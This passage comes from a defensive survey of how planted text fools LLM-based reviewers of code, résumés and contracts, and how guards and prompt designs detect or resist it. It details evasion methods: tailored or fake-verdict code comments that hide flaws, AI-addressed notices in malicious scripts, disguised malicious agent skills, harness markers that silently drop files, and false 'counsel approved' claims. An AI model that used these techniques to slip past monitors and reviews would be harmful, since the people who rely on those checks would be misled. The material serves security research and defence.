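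Pooling ALIBI's four detectors shows what adaptation adds:

| Comment | Tries per flaw, at most | Detected flaws hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 1 | 9% |
| Tailored note | 1 | 32% |
| Tailored step-by-step analysis | 1 | 37% |
| Ten tailored comments | 10 | 72% |
| Ten tailored comments, rewritten up to five times | 60 | 96% |

Tailoring makes a single comment more than three times as effective, and repeated tries add the rest, though some of those may succeed by luck. If a detector missed a flaw in 2% of readings regardless of the comment, 60 readings would produce at least one miss 70% of the time. An author who tests comments on a private copy of the detector can't count on the same luck in the real review, unless the detector always gives the same answer for the same file. Testing 60 harmless comments per flaw would show how much of the 96% is due to luck.

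Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026), in *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, put meaningless strings of characters into code comments. Random strings hid 13.2% of the flaws that were otherwise detected, while strings optimised against a model hid 91.5%.

Adaptation thus explains most of ALIBI's success against its own detectors. Adapted comments might not defeat Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2, because ALIBI's detectors use older or much smaller models. Null-pointer flaws may also be easier to excuse, since they often depend on code elsewhere, whereas Thornton's programs were mostly 15 to 60 lines long and self-contained. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, for 87% of the flaws that GPT-4o had found, at least one of five kinds of edit hid the flaw, but the figure for GPT-5-mini was only 44%. They had optimised the strings on a different model, so strings tuned to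 GPT-5-mini might do better.

Evron (2026), in *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet*, ran the scanner RepoAudit with GPT-6 Astra, a current frontier model, on code containing a planted safety comment. The scanner dropped a real finding in one of three runs, but three runs are too few to estimate a rate.

An attacker can put a fake verdict in a code comment, written in the detector's own output format. Evron reports that in the study by Sun and colleagues, such comments hid 55% to 99% of detected flaws without any optimisation. The attacker has to know the format, but anyone can read it in an open-source tool.

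### Notices to AI in real scripts

Attackers already put text meant for AI scanners in their code. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) describes scripts that the company found in March 2026 on Workers, its service for running customers' code, where users were trying to run proxy traffic. One script contained thousands of repetitive lines in several languages, addressed to AI and claiming that the code was safe. Cloudflare's analysts noticed the script because of this text.

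The company then added similar notices to 100 scripts it already knew were malicious or abusive, and tested seven unnamed models on them. One of the cheaper models flagged 90% of the scripts when they had no notices, but as few as 67% when they had up to 20. With 1,000 notices, several models became more likely to flag the scripts.

Cloudflare concludes that notices work best when they make up less than 1% of a file. Average detection was 53% for those files, against 67% without notices and 99% when notices exceeded a quarter of the file. File size could explain much of this pattern. A few notices make up less than 1% of a file mainly when the file is large, and the models missed most large files anyway. They caught nearly all scripts under 500 kilobytes but only 12% to 18% of those over 3 megabytes, often because harmless library code surrounded the malicious part. Adding a large library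 may therefore hide malicious code better than adding notices.

### Deleting the comments

Cloudflare recommends removing comments before the review, but Thornton advises against it. In Thornton's tests, removing comments raised detection from 94% to 97% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 92% to 96% for GPT-5.2, but lowered it from 93% to 89% for DeepSeek Chat and from 92% to 91% for Sonar Pro. These differences are weak grounds for a general rule. DeepSeek's 89% is its score on code that never had comments, and the figures after removal include results for comment styles that Thornton tested only on easier programs.

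Wu and Nita-Rotaru also reject removing all comments, because earlier research found that honest comments help models detect flaws. A buyer can keep that benefit by reviewing the code both with and without comments. Thornton had the models read each program both ways and kept every flaw that either reading found, which gave a detection rate of 96.1%. With this method, a planted comment cannot hide a flaw that the model finds in the bare code. It doubles the number of model calls and probably produces more false flags, though Thornton did not measure false flags.

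Analyzing code without its comments helps only if later steps cannot overrule the result. Wu and Nita-Rotaru gave each detector a separate analysis of the comment-free code, but also showed it the comments before its final verdict. The attack then failed completely against VulnLLM-R but still hid 96% of the flaws from VulTrial, whose later debate agents overruled the first analysis. Only telling the detectors to distrust comments left the attack's success rate above 90% against three of the four.

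In the same study, the best results came from a second model that deletes any comment it cannot verify from the code. Fewer than 3% of the attack comments got past this filter. But the attacker had written those comments to fool the detectors and had no chance to rewrite them to get past the filter.

Deleting comments also leaves other text in place. Sun and colleagues hid flaws by renaming variables and adding code that never runs. Cloudflare suggests replacing variable names with neutral ones, which addresses the renaming.

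Thornton's most successful defence was to give the model warnings from static analysis, which is conventional software that checks code against fixed rules. With these warnings, the model caught 27 of 57 flaws that had been missed. The test favoured this defence because Thornton had already confirmed that static analysis could detect every flaw in the set. The gain would be smaller for flaws that no rule covers.

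### Malicious code that looks like a mistake

A reviewer who runs a program does not have to rely on what its author wrote about it, but a test shows only how the program behaves on the inputs tested. The flawed functions in ALIBI passed the available tests. An author can also write code that does harm only after receiving a signal that no tester will send.

In *PhantomSkill*, Lin and Yu (2026) hid attacks in agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that give a coding agent new abilities. They took openly malicious scripts, such as ones that steal passwords, and had a model rewrite each one as code with an ordinary-looking security weakness. The attacker could later exploit the weakness to get the original effect. Until then, the skill did its advertised job.

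| Reviewer | Openly malicious scripts flagged | Disguised scripts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor with GLM-4.7-Flash | 10.0% | 2.2% |
| Cursor with Qwen3-Coder-30B | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Cursor with GPT-5.5 | 25.4% | 11.4% |
| Cursor with Claude Opus 4.7 | 93.3% | 90.0% |
| Mondoo scanner | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Cisco scanner, fixed rules | 24.0% | 17.1% |
| Cisco scanner with GPT-4o | 100.0% | 76.3% |
| Snyk scanner | 100.0% | 98.9% |

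Cursor is a coding agent that can run on different models, and the other products are security scanners. The choice of reviewer mattered far more than the disguise. A buyer would also need to know how often each one flags harmless packages, since a scanner that flags everything would score 100% here.

Cisco's rule-based scanner reported a weakness in every disguised script but classified only 17.1% of them as malicious. A company that blocks malware but only records weaknesses for later repair would let most of these packages through, even though the dangerous code is visible. Lin and Yu therefore advise reviewers to treat an exploitable weakness in a skill as a possible attack. That seems right for a package from a stranger, even though it will sometimes penalise an honest programmer's mistake.

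The disguise barely raised the attack's success rate. With GPT-5.5, the harmful effect occurred in 58.8% of trials, against 57.0% for scripts that were only obfuscated. The main advantage of the disguise was that 96.6% of the disguised skills still worked normally, compared with 73.3% for obfuscation alone, so a user would have less reason to suspect anything.

Lin and Yu also recommend containment, restricting the files and network connections that installed code can use. This gives a software buyer some protection if a review wrongly passes the code as clean, whereas a buyer who has signed a bad contract has no equivalent protection.

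### Findings lost outside the model

These rates apply only if the model reads the code and its answer reaches the report. Evron examined 12 open-source scanning tools and found 13 kinds of places where the program around the model drops code or findings. An empty report can therefore mean the code is clean, the model missed the flaw, or the model never received the flawed code.

Some tools let markers in the code they scan determine what they review or report. Programmers can put a marker on a line to silence a warning from Semgrep, a widely used static-analysis program. Cisco's ai-deep-sast ran Semgrep without the option that overrides such markers, so an author could remove a finding by adding a marker. Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review skipped all of a file's changes if a marker for machine-generated code appeared anywhere in them. Ordinary code acts on both kinds of marker, so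 an attacker does not need to deceive a model.

Other tools discard the model's answer if it isn't in the expected format. Rivian's ai-sast accepted a finding only if the reply began with one particular word, and treated every other reply as "no vulnerability". The research tool iris turned a reply it couldn't parse into an empty result. A code's author could exploit this by disrupting the model's reply, without persuading the model of anything. In Cloudflare's tests, 1,000 notices made some frontier models return garbled text or refuse to answer. Cloudflare left malformed replies out of its detection rates, but a tool like ai-sast would have counted them as clean.

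These failures don't show up in the report because a report normally lists findings, and a file that never reaches the model produces none. Evron calls a loss silent if neither the report nor any documented output file names the missing item or gives a count of skipped items that can be tied to it. A loss recorded only in a log is still silent, since the person reading the report won't see the log.

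In a demonstration, Evron placed one dangerous Python file in a test folder, gave it no file extension and added the marker for generated code. The running application still loaded the file. Six tools dropped the code before their models could read it. Four did so because the extension was missing, one because of the folder and one because of the marker. Only Visa's tool disclosed the omission, by counting the excluded folder in its report. Knostic's OpenAnt also normally counts skipped test files, but its extension check discarded this one before the count.

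Evron tested only how the tools selected files, so a model that can open files itself might still have found this one. Evron didn't estimate how often such losses happen in real projects. He helps maintain two of the 12 tools, OpenAnt and raptor, and examined them most closely. Their maintainers have since fixed the problems in both, and Rivian has confirmed fixes to its tool.

A better model would not have helped, because it would never have received the file. Four of Evron's six tools dropped the file for the same reason, so requiring several agents to agree before a change goes in, as Monperrus proposes, would not necessarily have helped either. Evron recommends that tools list everything they skip, with the reason, and record errors and unreadable replies as "not analyzed". A buyer could then check that list against the files in the package and hold back any change that the model has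 not fully read.

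## Screening documents before the review

Once the whole document reaches the tool, a buyer can have software check it for planted passages before or during the review. The software can look for a difference between the visible page and the extracted text, which suggests that somebody hid something, and for wording that reads like an order to a machine. A buyer needs both checks, because comparing the page with the text can find a hidden list of skills, and checking the wording can find a clause in plain view.

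### Two detectors for hidden text

Zhang and colleagues, whose count put hidden text in about 1% of résumés, built two detectors around the first signal. The cheaper one, the Hybrid Cascade Detector, starts with rules. It measures four properties of each piece of text in a PDF:

- **Size.** Type smaller than 4 points is suspicious.
- **Colour.** The detector treats the text colour and the background colour as points with red, green and blue coordinates from 0 to 255, and computes d = √[(r₁ − r₂)² + (g₁ − g₂)² + (b₁ − b₂)²]. Black on white gives about 442. Anything below 15 is suspicious.
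- **Variance.** It draws the region as an image and takes the standard deviation of the pixel intensities. A value below 3.0 means that the region looks uniform, as if it held no text.
- **Ink.** It counts the pixels that differ from the background. If they fill less than 1.5% of the region, the text exists in the file but leaves almost no mark on the page.

About 2% of résumés contain at least one suspicious excerpt. A language model then reads only those excerpts and decides whether each is an attempt at manipulation or an accident. If the model judges even one excerpt deliberate, the detector flags the résumé and reports that excerpt so a recruiter can check it quickly.

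The other detector, the Visual Discrepancy Analyzer, turns every page into an image, extracts the text separately, and gives both to a model that can read images. The model lists any extracted text that it cannot find in the image and judges whether somebody hid it on purpose. This can catch tricks that the four rules don't cover. For example, Thienpreecha and Subramanian describe fonts that display one character and give the extractor another. Such text has a normal size, colour and amount of ink, so the rules would probably pass it, but comparing the image with the extracted text could reveal the difference.

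Both detectors used GPT-5 in the tests. Precision is the share of flags that are correct.

| | Rules, then a model | Page images against text |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 86.1% | 92.7% |
| Average time per résumé | 1.35 seconds | 24.82 seconds |
| Average cost per résumé | $0.0001 | $0.0134 |
| Time for 200,000 résumés | 75 hours | 1,380 hours |
| Cost for 200,000 résumés | $20 | $2,680 |

Even the expensive detector costs little compared with a lawyer's time, so a contract buyer should worry more about whether it finishes. Of the 83,277 résumés in the newer collection, only 62,029 got a valid result from both detectors. Most of the failures happened because the page comparison timed out, mainly on unusually long résumés, and contracts are often that long. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing one page at a time, and a buyer should record any document that times out as unchecked.

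### Where the detectors agree

The two detectors agreed that 61,151 of the 62,029 résumés were clean. Both flagged 517, the rules alone flagged 276, and the page comparison alone flagged 85. When the researchers checked flagged résumés by hand, they found deliberately hidden text in all 100 they checked that both detectors had flagged, in 60 of 100 that only the rules had flagged, and in 41 of the 85 that only the page comparison had flagged.

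These figures also show what a buyer would get by combining the detectors:

| A résumé is flagged if | Flagged | Estimated correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| the rules detector flags it | 793 | 683 | 86.1% |
| the page comparison flags it | 602 | 558 | 92.7% |
| either flags it | 878 | 724 | 82.4% |
| both flag it | 517 | 517 | about 100% |

Requiring both flags would eliminate nearly all the false alarms but miss 207 of the 724 real cases, or 29%. An employer that rejects flagged applicants automatically has a strong reason to accept those misses. An employer that only asks a recruiter to look at the excerpt can reasonably act on either flag.

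The two detectors make different mistakes. The rules flag decorative text, watermark remnants, and oddly formatted headers and footers. The page comparison sometimes reports plainly visible text as hidden, because the model makes errors when matching a long extract against many images. A recruiter can dismiss these false reports by looking at the page.

Other types of document have their own harmless mismatches between the page and the extracted text. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) tested page-against-text checks on harmless PDFs. The checks rarely reported hidden instructions, but they raised many font alarms on academic papers. LaTeX, the typesetting program that many scientists use, often embeds fonts without a table matching each shape to a character. The page looks right, but the extractor has to guess the characters. The researchers inspected 30 of the font alarms,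 and all were harmless. A conference that treated every mismatch as an attack would therefore accuse people merely for using LaTeX.

Murray avoids most of this by combining both signals. His tool, PhantomLint, first searches the extracted text for passages that resemble any on a list of typical instructions, then reads an image of only those passages to see whether the words are visible. On the papers accepted at the 2025 ICML conference, its false-positive rate was about 0.092%, or roughly one paper in 1,100. However, a hidden list of programming languages doesn't resemble an instruction, so PhantomLint with its standard list would probably never check whether it was visible. hireEZ's detectors suit résumés better because they look for hidden text first and analyse its meaning afterwards.

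Removing a passage is also harder than noticing one. Barach's detector missed few of his synthetic hostile résumés and flagged no clean ones, but 16.7% of the attacks still changed the screening result when he relied on filtering alone. A buyer shouldn't assume that a document cleaned by software is safe to review.

### Eleven guards on real contracts

Guards usually check the wording. Most are small classifiers that read a stretch of text and return a score between 0 and 1, and the vendor sets a threshold, commonly 0.5. Heimann and colleagues ran eleven guards on two collections of clean contracts, a private one of 683 commercial contracts from Ivo's own review service and a public one of 510 contracts that companies had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. They counted a contract as flagged if any chunk scored above the threshold.

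To test detection, they inserted nine passages that give instructions into 60 contracts from each collection. They report the result as an AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a guard gives a hostile document a higher score than a clean one. A perfect guard has an AUC of 1, and one that guesses has 0.5. They use a paired version, which compares each hostile contract with its own clean copy.

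| Guard | Clean contracts flagged, private | Clean contracts flagged, public | Paired AUC, private | Paired AUC, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| ProtectAI v1 | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Wolf Defender | 5.0% | 4.1% | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| PIGuard | 8.6% | 12.0% | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Horizon Labs | 15.4% | 11.8% | 0.90 | 0.89 |
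| Prompt Guard 1 | 17.4% | 6.1% | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 60.6% | 42.5% | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| TestSavant | 78.6% | 78.0% | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| deepset | 91.4% | 100% | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| DistilBERT | 92.4% | 100% | 0.68 | 0.56 |

The guard with no false flags has an AUC no better than chance, so it doesn't flag hostile contracts either. The second version of ProtectAI's guard flags about a hundred times as many clean private contracts as the first, which is a reason to retest guards after every update.

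Horizon Labs has the highest AUC, but most of that score may come from detecting added text, whether or not the text is hostile. When the researchers inserted harmless paragraphs into the private contracts, its AUC was still 0.83. A buyer couldn't compare the two versions anyway, because a supplier doesn't send the clean copy along with the hostile one.

Heimann and colleagues also wrote a baseline of five text patterns, based on well-known phrases for telling a model to disregard its instructions. It flagged 0.3% of the private contracts and none of the public ones, and it caught 22.2% of the hostile documents, which corresponds to two of the nine passages. No guard both raised fewer false flags and caught more hostile documents than this baseline. A developer can write such patterns in an afternoon, so a vendor's guard should at least improve on them.

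### Long contracts get flagged more often

Part of the false-flag problem is arithmetic. If a guard wrongly flags a share q of clean chunks, and each chunk is an independent trial, the chance that it flags a clean contract of n chunks is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q at 1%, a contract of 13 chunks, the median in both collections, has a 12% chance of being falsely flagged. The longest contract in the private collection, with 358 chunks, has a 97% chance. The true figures will differ because chunks from the same contract resemble each other, but a vendor that quotes an error rate per chunk still makes its guard sound far more accurate than it will be on whole contracts.

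Rates measured on other kinds of text are no safer to rely on. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen detectors on the records and messages that software tools return to AI agents. The Horizon Labs detector flagged 0.0% and 0.7% of harmless outputs on two test sets, compared with 15.4% and 11.8% of contracts in Heimann's tests. Contracts are longer, which explains some of the gap.

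Liu also traced why scores on public benchmarks mislead. When each detector's threshold allowed 1% false positives, PIGuard caught 95.1% of attacks on BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and code, but only 2.1% on AgentDojo, which imitates an agent's tools. PIGuard's published training data contains 1,116 BIPIA inputs. It also contains most of the attack sentences from another collection, but only as short prompts. When Liu put those sentences inside tool outputs, PIGuard detected 52.1% of the ones it had trained on and 55.8% of the ones it hadn't. Training on an attack sentence didn't help PIGuard detect it when the surrounding text was unfamiliar. A buyer should therefore ask whether the guard was trained on anything that looks like a contract. Kholkar and Ahuja's *CAPTURE* also found that guards tested in specific contexts missed many attacks and raised too many false alarms.

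Changing the question can also change how the detectors rank. When Heimann's team repeated its test with passages about confidentiality instead of service levels, ProtectAI v2's AUC on the private contracts rose from 0.37 to 0.77, and deepset's fell from 0.83 to 0.63.

### Passages that guards miss

A guard can miss a planted passage because it can't detect the passage even on its own, or because the surrounding contract text makes the passage harder to detect. Heimann and colleagues separated these causes by scoring each passage alone and then inside contracts that the guard had not flagged before the passage was added. The table separates the four passages that imitate orders or system messages from the five written like contract language.

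| Guard | Order-like, flagged alone | The same ones inside contracts | Contract-like, flagged alone | The same ones inside contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon Labs | 4 of 4 | 99% | 2 of 5 | 54% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 2 of 4 | 90% | 0 of 5 | – |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 3 of 4 | 67% | 2 of 5 | 3% |
| Wolf Defender | 3 of 4 | 67% | 0 of 5 | – |
| PIGuard | 4 of 4 | 54% | 1 of 5 | 5% |
| ProtectAI v1 | 3 of 4 | 2% | 0 of 5 | – |

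ProtectAI v1 is the clearest case of dilution. It flags three of the four order-like passages on their own, but only 2% of the contracts that contain them. Horizon Labs does best, though it also flags 38% of the same contracts when the added paragraph is harmless.

Smaller chunks would reduce dilution, but a buyer who cuts contracts into smaller pieces may get more false flags. The team tested clean text at lengths down to two tokens, and Prompt Guard 1's flag rate jumped by 37 percentage points when the text shrank from 96 tokens to 64.

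The contract-like passages are a different problem, since most guards don't recognise them even when they are scanned alone. To find out what guards respond to, the researchers built 504 sentences from interchangeable parts. Adding a stock phrase about ignoring earlier instructions raised Prompt Guard 2's score by an average of 0.90, almost the whole scale. Naming an AI system as the reader lowered the score for more than half of the guards, even though honest contracts seldom address an AI system. Only Wolf Defender separated harmful instructions from harmless ones to any great extent, and its flag rates for the two differed by 28 percentage points.

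Claims that contain no instructions, such as a false statement that counsel has approved the terms, got past nearly every guard. Excluding the guards that flag every contract, only Prompt Guard 1 flagged one of the three claims on its own. When that claim was inside a contract, Prompt Guard 1 flagged it 2% of the time, the same rate as for harmless additions. Adjusting the threshold can't fix this, because the claims scored no higher than ordinary text.

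### Asking a language model instead

Heimann and colleagues then gave the job to general-purpose models. Their prompt asks whether an excerpt contains text planted to manipulate an automated reader, and sets a two-part test based on whom an instruction addresses and what effect it has. Claude Opus 4.8, the larger model, had a paired AUC of 1.00 on both collections. Claude Haiku 4.5, which is cheaper, had 0.98 on the private contracts and 0.97 on the public ones. (The paper's text puts the best ordinary guard at 0.814, but its results table has 0.898. Haiku is ahead of either.)

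Haiku's weakness is that it wrongly flags honest requests to AI reviewers, including 80% of the contracts that asked them only to mention the effective date. The researchers tried two remedies. The first ignores any flag about which Haiku is less than 95% confident. The second is a cascade, in which Haiku reads every chunk and Opus rechecks only those that Haiku flags.

| | Instruction passages caught | Clean contracts flagged | Harmless requests flagged |
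|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku alone | 90.0% | 1.67% | 80.0% |
| Haiku, at least 95% confident | 84.4% | 0.53% | 65.0% |
| Haiku, then Opus | 90.0% | 0.00% | 0.0% |

The cascade costs 0.02 cents more per contract than Haiku alone, and less than a sixth as much as running Opus on every chunk. Both models also caught some of the claims that contain no instructions. Opus applied the definition more strictly and caught fewer of them than Haiku, so the recheck probably discards some of Haiku's correct alarms.

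The false-positive rate of zero in the table may be based on only 60 contracts. The paper states that its false-positive rates cover every contract in each collection, but Haiku's rates of 1.67% and 5.00% cannot be shares of 683 and 510 contracts. They match one in 60 and three in 60, and the detection tests used 60 contracts. If the models' false-positive rates do come from 60 contracts, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%.

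The people who ran the study work for a company that sells contract review, and they wrote both the passages and the prompt that detects them. They acknowledge that they tested only English-language US commercial contracts, with one question per attack. They also acknowledge that they measured cost on a single collection and question and didn't measure delay. The gap between the models and the guards is large enough to hold despite most of these limits, but a buyer should expect detection to fall below 90% on passages that somebody else has written.

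### From error rates to a pile of alerts

Hostile documents are rare, which affects how people reading a guard's alerts should interpret its accuracy. Zhang and colleagues tested three general-purpose detectors on 10,000 résumés, of which 100 were hostile. The counts below are calculated from their published precision and recall (the share of hostile documents that a detector catches). PromptArmor here refers to a method of prompting a model to find injections, not the security firm of the same name that tested vLex.

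| Detector | Recall | Precision | Résumés flagged | Hostile ones found | Honest ones flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataSentinel | 87% | 0.9% | about 9,700 | 87 | about 9,600 |
| PromptArmor | 7% | 58.3% | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| PromptGuard | 5% | 45.5% | 11 | 5 | 6 |

DataSentinel has a recall of 87%, but if a recruiter spends three minutes on each alert, checking them all would take about 480 hours, compared with 500 hours to read all 10,000 résumés. Its precision is slightly below the 1% of résumés that are hostile, so she would do no worse by picking résumés at random. About 99 in 100 alerts would be wrong, which would soon cause alert fatigue.

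PromptArmor gives her twelve alerts, or about 36 minutes of work, and more than half are right, so she will trust them. The danger is that she will also trust the résumés without an alert. Those 9,988 résumés still include 93 hostile ones, a rate of 0.93% compared with 1% before screening, so the absence of an alert is almost no evidence that a résumé is clean.

The test was hard for detectors that look for instructions. Its hostile examples were résumés that both of hireEZ's detectors had flagged. If these resembled the rest of the newer collection, only about ten contained an instruction, and PromptArmor may have found most of those. A model that catches 90% of instructions in contracts could fail this test for the same reason.

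For a planned system, the same arithmetic works in a formula. If π is the share of hostile documents, r the recall and f the share of clean documents wrongly flagged,

precision = rπ / [rπ + f(1 − π)]

A good guard might catch 87% of hostile documents and wrongly flag 1% of clean ones. If 1% of all documents are hostile, 47% of its flags are correct, but if only one in 1,000 is hostile, 8% are. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth for contracts, so a buyer should set the false-flag rate, f, according to how many false alarms its staff can read.

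This dependence also makes published scores hard to compare. Augey, Levy and Akdemir presented *RAPIDS*, a résumé detector, at the computational linguistics conference ACL in 2026. According to Heimann and colleagues, its evaluation tested a fine-tuned detector on synthetic snippets and reported an aggregate F1, which is 2Pr/(P + r) for precision P and recall r. The guard in the last paragraph would have an F1 of 0.93 on a test set that is half hostile and 0.61 on one that is 1% hostile. F1 also doesn't show whether the errors harm the buyer or honest applicants.

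### Honest authors who keep getting flagged

At the rates Zhang and colleagues measured, hireEZ's rules detector would flag about 128 résumés in 10,000, including 18 from honest applicants. That is a small number for the employer, but the consequences for those applicants may be serious. These mistaken flags usually result from a template or a file converter, so every employer that uses the detector could flag the same résumé, and the applicant would never learn why.

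Contract guards place a much heavier burden on suppliers. If 10 of 1,000 contracts were hostile, PIGuard would flag about 86 honest suppliers, based on its false-positive rate on the private contracts. Even if it also caught all ten attackers, about nine in ten flags would be wrong. Heimann and colleagues found that damage from scanning, which a supplier could fix by sending a better file, explained only about 3% of the variation in scores. They recommend that a flag alert a lawyer instead of blocking the review, but this protects suppliers only as long as the lawyer keeps reading the alerts.

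### Steering the guard

A guard reads the same hostile text as the review system, so an author may try to influence it too. Instructions in the text can't direct the small classifiers, which only return a score, but an author can avoid the phrases that raise that score. Liu warns that an attacker who knew the detector or judge would lower every detection rate in his tests, so he calls those rates upper bounds. The same caution applies to Heimann's 90%, because no author in that study rewrote a passage after seeing the guard's answer. The comment writers in the ALIBI experiments did revise their comments after seeing the answers of code detectors, and they hid 96% of the flaws.

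A prompted model can follow instructions in the text it screens, which makes it easier to steer in principle. But the document's author has a harder task than before, because the same passage must get a "yes" about service levels from one model and a "no" about manipulation from another, and any sentence that tries to persuade the guard is itself evidence of manipulation. An order is unlikely to get both answers. A calm claim that counsel has approved the terms has a better chance, because it contains little for the guard to flag.

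What a model looks for also depends on what it is asked. Liu asked two small models whether a tool's output tried to make an assistant do something the user hadn't requested. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, caught 69% and 61% of two kinds of attack involving code, but only 1% of attacks that changed how the assistant answered the user's own question, which are the closest to an attack on a verdict. A buyer who reuses a guard prompt written for agents may therefore be screening for the wrong attacks.

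In the cascade, the author only has to fool Haiku, because Opus never sees a chunk that Haiku passes. Sending Opus a random sample of those chunks would show the buyer how often Haiku is fooled.

hireEZ's detectors have a similar weak point where the model decides whether hidden text is deliberate. A hidden passage could pose as a leftover from a file converter. The rules on size, colour, variance and ink don't interpret the text, so no wording can talk them out of a finding. An employer could skip the model and send every suspicious excerpt to a recruiter. By the published figures, that would mean about 200 résumés to check in every 10,000 instead of 128.

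## Designing the review so that a passage changes less

Every screening method lets some planted passages through, so a buyer should also design the review to limit the effect of those that reach the model. The choices below follow the order a document moves through the tool, from opening the file to acting on the answer.

### Reading the page instead of the text layer

A tool can turn each page into an image and have a model read the image, so the model sees what a person would. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* rates this as the strongest defence against PDFs whose text layer differs from the visible page, provided the tool does it consistently.

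Only 11 of the 25 tricks in that study use hidden text. The other 14 change what software extracts from fully visible text. For example, a PDF can attach replacement text to a phrase, a feature meant for accessibility and copying. A supplier could use it to print "reasonable efforts" on the page while giving the tool "99.9% availability", and a filter for hidden text would find nothing to remove.

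The researchers tested seven commercial services through their APIs and counted a trick as working if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts. Between 12 and 21 tricks worked on each service. The software that prepares the file mattered more than the model. The same 15 tricks worked on three Claude models of different sizes, while 21 worked on GPT-5.4 through OpenAI and 17 on the same model through Microsoft's Azure. Upgrading the model may therefore not remove the weakness.

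Gemini's web chat seemed to read pages as images, and none of the 25 tricks worked on it in documents of 1, 40 or 80 pages. In a 120-page document with the attack on the last page, 21 worked. The researchers suspect that the service switches to text extraction for long documents to save money, and it doesn't tell the user. A supplier could exploit such a switch by adding annexes to lengthen a contract. A buyer should ask the vendor whether the tool reads every page as an image regardless of document length, and have the tool record how it read each page.

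Reading pages as images does not stop passages in plain view, including all the templates that Heimann and colleagues wrote. It also exposes the model to words inside pictures, which text extraction skips, and the model may misread a figure in a poor scan. As a rough guide to the expense, the page comparison in the hireEZ study cost just over a cent and took about 25 seconds per résumé.

### Fences and trained separation

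When the tool assembles the prompt, it can put markers around the contract and add a statement that nothing between them is an instruction. Spotlighting is a family of such marking methods. Another method, sandwiching, repeats the buyer's question after the untrusted text.

Developers can also train a model to keep instructions and data apart. StruQ reserves certain markers for the developer and trains the model to follow instructions only from the developer's part of the prompt. SecAlign trains the model to prefer answers that ignore planted instructions, and instruction hierarchies train it to rank several sources by authority. A buyer that rents a model can add its own fence, which takes about 55 tokens in Barach's version, but usually only the model's developer can do the training.

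Zhang, Bertran and colleagues at Amazon, who are unconnected with the hireEZ study, tested defences for agents in *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026). Agents are models that use tools to carry out tasks. In one of the 90 cases, an agent must settle a dispute over a damaged item. The order record allows a refund of $899.99, but the buyer's evidence contains a passage meant to raise it to $1,074.99. Some versions of the passage order the agent to pay the higher amount, and others falsely state that it is the authorised total.

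The table shows averages over five models. The last column gives the share of tasks that the agent completed when nobody attacked it.

| Defence | Orders that succeeded | False statements of fact that succeeded | All attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 18.6% | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| Spotlighting | 12.7% | 18.9% | 15.6% | 98.7% |
| Sandwiching | 6.3% | 15.8% | 10.4% | 98.5% |
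| DRIFT's isolator, which deletes suspected passages | 2.4% | 12.1% | 6.6% | 98.0% |
| ARGUS, which requires evidence for an action | 8.1% | 12.3% | 9.8% | 78.9% |
| Progent, which restricts tool use | 12.4% | 18.1% | 15.4% | 74.9% |
| CaMeL, which restricts data flows | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 13.3% |

Sandwiching cut successful orders by more than half but successful false statements by only 15%. Spotlighting had little effect on either. False statements may work even better in contract review, because the tool usually has only the contract. The agents could check the claim because their instructions identified the record that settled the amount.

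The figures also come from passages that nobody had rewritten to defeat these defences. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) collects results from attackers who did adapt. Nasr and colleagues' attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against spotlighting and sandwiching, and 96% of the time against a version of SecAlign. Jia and colleagues' attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time against StruQ on one test set. Against the original SecAlign, they succeeded 88% of the time on that set and 46% on another. An instruction hierarchy on GPT-4o-mini failed about 70% of the time even against standard attacks.

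Rehearsal also helps attackers against newer models. Narisetty and colleagues report that, in adaptive tests of Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments, attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. A supplier that licenses the same tool as the buyer can make a hundred attempts.

A fence is still worth adding because it takes so little effort. The tool must first delete any copies of its fence markers from the contract, or a supplier could use one to close the fence early. But neither a fence nor trained separation helps when the model correctly treats a false statement as data and still accepts it as true.

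### ResumeShield's zero

In *ResumeShield*, Barach reports that a fence around the résumé reduced attack success from 100% to zero. The screener was a short program that imitates a language model. It divides the prompt into the employer's instructions, the fenced résumé and any leftover text. It looks for orders only in the leftover text, and returns the top score if it finds one. It scores the fenced résumé on merit and ignores any orders inside it.

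The zero therefore results from how Barach wrote the program. The 100% without defences largely does too, because the program always follows any instruction it detects outside the fence.

| Defence in the simulation | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Redacting known instructions | 61.1% |
| Removing text that a browser would not show | 33.3% |
| All three filters | 16.7% |
| Fence alone | 0% |
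| Filters and fence | 0% |

Barach says that a real model would respect a fence only partly and that the zero does not predict how a deployed system would perform. But he maintains that the ordering generalises, with separation beating filtering.

The ordering depends on the same assumption. Suppose that a real model obeys a share u of unfenced orders and a share q of fenced ones. The filters let one attack in six through, so filtering alone leaves u/6 of the attacks effective, while the fence alone leaves q. The fence is better only if

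q < u/6

In the Amazon tests, orders succeeded 0.85 times as often with spotlighting as without it, and 0.42 times as often with sandwiching. Both ratios are well above one-sixth, so on these figures the filters would work better. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ and an author who studied the filters could get more than one attack in six past them.

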